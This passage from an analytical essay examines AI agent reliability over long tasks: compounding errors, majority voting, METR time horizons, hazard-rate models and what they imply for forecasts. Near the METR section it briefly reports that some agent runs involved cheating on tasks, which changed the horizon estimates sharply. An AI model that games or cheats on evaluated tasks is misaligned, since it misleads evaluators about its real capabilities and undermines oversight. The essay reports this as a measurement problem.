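Developments since 2022 have not settled the matter. Models have improved much faster than the title of Marcus's essay suggests, though they remain inconsistent, as he predicted. Many current systems also run programs, search the web or use proof checkers, so part of the improvement has come from the kind of combination he recommended.

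### Compounding errors

LeCun has also used an argument that leads from residual error to a limit on capability. Suppose each step of a task has a probability e of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent, the probability of completing n steps is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per step, an agent completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. For any error rate above zero, the probability of completing the task falls towards zero as the task gets longer.

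| Error per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

The same arithmetic also favours scaling. Cutting the error per step to a tenth makes the longest feasible task ten times as long, even when the gain in accuracy looks tiny, such as from 99.9% to 99.99%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, takes its title from this effect. The researchers gave models a plan and all the necessary facts, then had them keep a running total over many turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even where smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

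Compounding errors put a ceiling on task length only if the error rate per step stops falling. If it never went below 0.1%, for example, tasks of more than about 700 steps would fail more often than not. The conjecture does not imply that the error rate has such a floor. It limits only how well a system does on its worst input, and a task of 10,000 ordinary steps might never contain that input.

### Correcting mistakes

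The compounding formula also assumes that no later step can repair an earlier mistake. But an agent that sees a program crash can find the fault and fix it, as a programmer would. Later steps then depend on earlier ones, so the agent's chance of success is no longer a product of independent probabilities. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them, only 0.1% of steps leave an unrepaired mistake, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

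Dependence between errors can also make performance worse. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained their own mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

Developers can also correct errors by asking for the same step several times and taking a vote. Suppose each answer is wrong 1% of the time, the answers are independent, and the majority wins:

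| Votes per step | Error per step after voting | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 0.03% | 97% | Practically zero |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99.9% | 0.005% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 99.997% | 71% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99.9999% | 99% |

Using nine times the computation makes success nearly certain on a task that would otherwise be hopeless. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a system that works on this principle. It solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially.

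The puzzle suits voting unusually well because it divides into identical small steps, each with one correct answer, and a simple rule for solving it has been known for more than a century. Much ordinary work can't be divided this way. Voting also fails when a model tends to repeat the same mistake. If a model gets a step wrong 60% of the time, always in the same way, a majority vote over nine answers will be wrong about 73% of the time. In the MAKER experiment, a few steps needed many more rounds of voting than the rest, and the developers discarded suspicious answers to reduce such correlated errors.

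### The half-life of an agent

To measure how AI agents' success depends on task length, METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length is measured in human time, so it reflects a task's difficulty. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

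Ord proposed a simple explanation of these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, like an atom that is equally likely to decay at any moment. If h is the 50% time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length then squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate, p, is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

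Ord's figure was close at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The ratios for newer models are mostly further below his figure. The table uses METR's numbers, and those for the current set of tasks come from METR's data file of October 2026, as reproduced on *METR Benchmarking*, a page by the technology publisher Metavert.

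| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (old tasks) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 h | 49 min | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 h | 66 min | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 h | 90 min | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 h | 70 min | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 54 min | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | 0.18 |

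The last ratio uses METR's central estimate of 17.4 hours. All of these ratios are rough. The ratio for Opus 4.5 nearly doubled when METR changed its tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours. But every ratio is below 0.32, so success falls more gradually with task length than Ord's formula implies. These agents do worse than he predicted on short tasks and better on very long ones.

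### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter k (unrelated to Floridi's constant). A k of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard rate, and a k below 1 means the failure rate declines as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, and estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. If a person and an agent had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

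A declining curve can have another cause, which Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing per minute on half of its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. Overall, it completes 63% of ten-minute tasks. If its hazard rate were constant, it would then complete 6% of hour-long tasks. It actually completes 27%, nearly all of them the easier kind, even though its failure rate does not fall during any single task.

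Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot distinguish these explanations, and uses repeated runs of the same task instead. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task of the same kind. If the failure rate declines as the task goes on, two successes on the shorter task are less likely than one on the longer task.

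Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a falling failure rate. For the five best models on METR's old tasks, the data suggested a rising failure rate, as would happen if errors compounded. On the newer tasks, the result depended on whether METR had timed people or relied on estimates of how long they would take. The single-author preprint also rests on assumptions that the data cannot test, including that tasks of different lengths vary in difficulty in the same way. An apparent rise could also simply mean that longer tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest.

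A model's reliability can vary widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. So if a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its success rate on a particular two-hour task can still be far from 50%. For many tasks, the outcome depends on whether the agent can do the task at all, and little on whether small errors accumulate.

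### The limits of METR's figures

The 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, who introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found doubling times of 204 and 207 days. If higher reliability were reaching a limit, the 80% horizon would be falling further behind the 50% horizon. It has not clearly done so, although many uses require reliability far above 80%.

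A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks were for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take them about thirty. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

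METR also had too few long tasks. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how it treated cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

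On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

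This suggests a more specific reason for doubt than residual error. Developers train models by rewarding success, which works best when a program can check the result quickly, as in coding and mathematics. Progress could slow on work where success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, such as choosing a direction for research. That limit would apply to one method of training and would depend on how easily someone can check the work rather than on the system's breadth.

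### Success on real work

Companies have begun to publish results from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, gives estimated success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If the hazard rate were constant, agents would have succeeded on about 21% of tasks twice as long in October, the square of 46%. The estimate of 35% is another sign that success falls more slowly with task length than it would at a constant hazard rate. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

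Naam reads the company data much more pessimistically. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. An extrapolation from METR's tests gives horizons 33 to 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than such extrapolations predicted.

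Some of the gap arises because the two scales differ: METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it might work up to ten times faster. Naam allows for this, but the gap he finds is too large for it to explain fully. His comparison is good evidence that forecasters should not read METR's horizons as the length of job an agent can do in an office. It does not indicate a ceiling, because OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months.

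### What Floridi expects of AI

Floridi's scepticism about machine intelligence is older than the conjecture and rests on other grounds. In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he called true AI logically possible but utterly implausible. He has since described AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can act successfully on the world without understanding anything. In 2024 he argued that enthusiasm for AI had the features of earlier technology bubbles, such as the dot-com boom of the 1990s.

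None of this follows from the inequality. A limit on certainty is not evidence for or against intelligence, since a calculator is reliable without understanding anything, and people who understand a great deal still often make mistakes. An investment bubble can also form around a technology that keeps improving, as happened with the internet.

In the conjecture paper, Floridi writes that accepting fallibility does not entail "paralysis or lack of ambition", and he suggests that new frameworks for AI agents may already be converging on the layered designs he recommends. His doubts about intelligence need a separate argument, and rejecting them is not a reason to reject the idea of a trade-off.

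### Adjusting a forecast

The conjecture gives forecasters no reason to adjust their estimates of average capability, meaning the difficulty and variety of tasks that models can usually do. The inequality is false as written, and a true version would still let average performance rise without limit. Spending, efficiency gains and the supply of tasks that a program can check are better reasons to change a forecast.

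High-reliability uses call for later dates, and the size of the delay depends on the shape of the success curve. Suppose the 50% horizon has just reached eight hours and goes on doubling every 129 days, METR's current estimate according to Metavert. The table shows how long other horizons would take to reach eight hours, if the shape of the curve stays the same:

| Success rate required | Delay with a constant hazard rate | Delay with a Weibull k of 0.6 |
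|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 2.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 3.3 years | 5.6 years |

The last two rows are extrapolations that nobody has tested. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Ord notes that METR's own type of curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull does, although the two fit the data about equally well, and he calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". A forecaster should give a wide range of dates for these uses and expect earlier dates where a proof checker or a similar filter can reject wrong answers.

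For unsupervised work, the effort of finding and repairing mistakes matters as much as their number. Suppose an agent succeeds 46% of the time on a three-hour task, like those in OpenAI's data. If a person needs 20 minutes to check the result and redoes the task after each failure, the average human time is 20 + 0.54 × 180, or about 117 minutes instead of 180. The agent therefore saves over an hour per task, but it saves nothing if checking takes longer than about 83 minutes. If nobody checks, more than half of the results passed on are wrong, and somebody else has to deal with the consequences.

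Forecasts of how much AI will help people at work can therefore rely mainly on 50% horizons and the effort of checking the AI's work. Forecasts of AI working alone need horizons measured at much higher success rates, particularly where a mistake is hard to undo. An agent that writes a faulty program can run the tests and try again, but one that deletes a customer's only copy of a file can't recover it, even if it notices the mistake.
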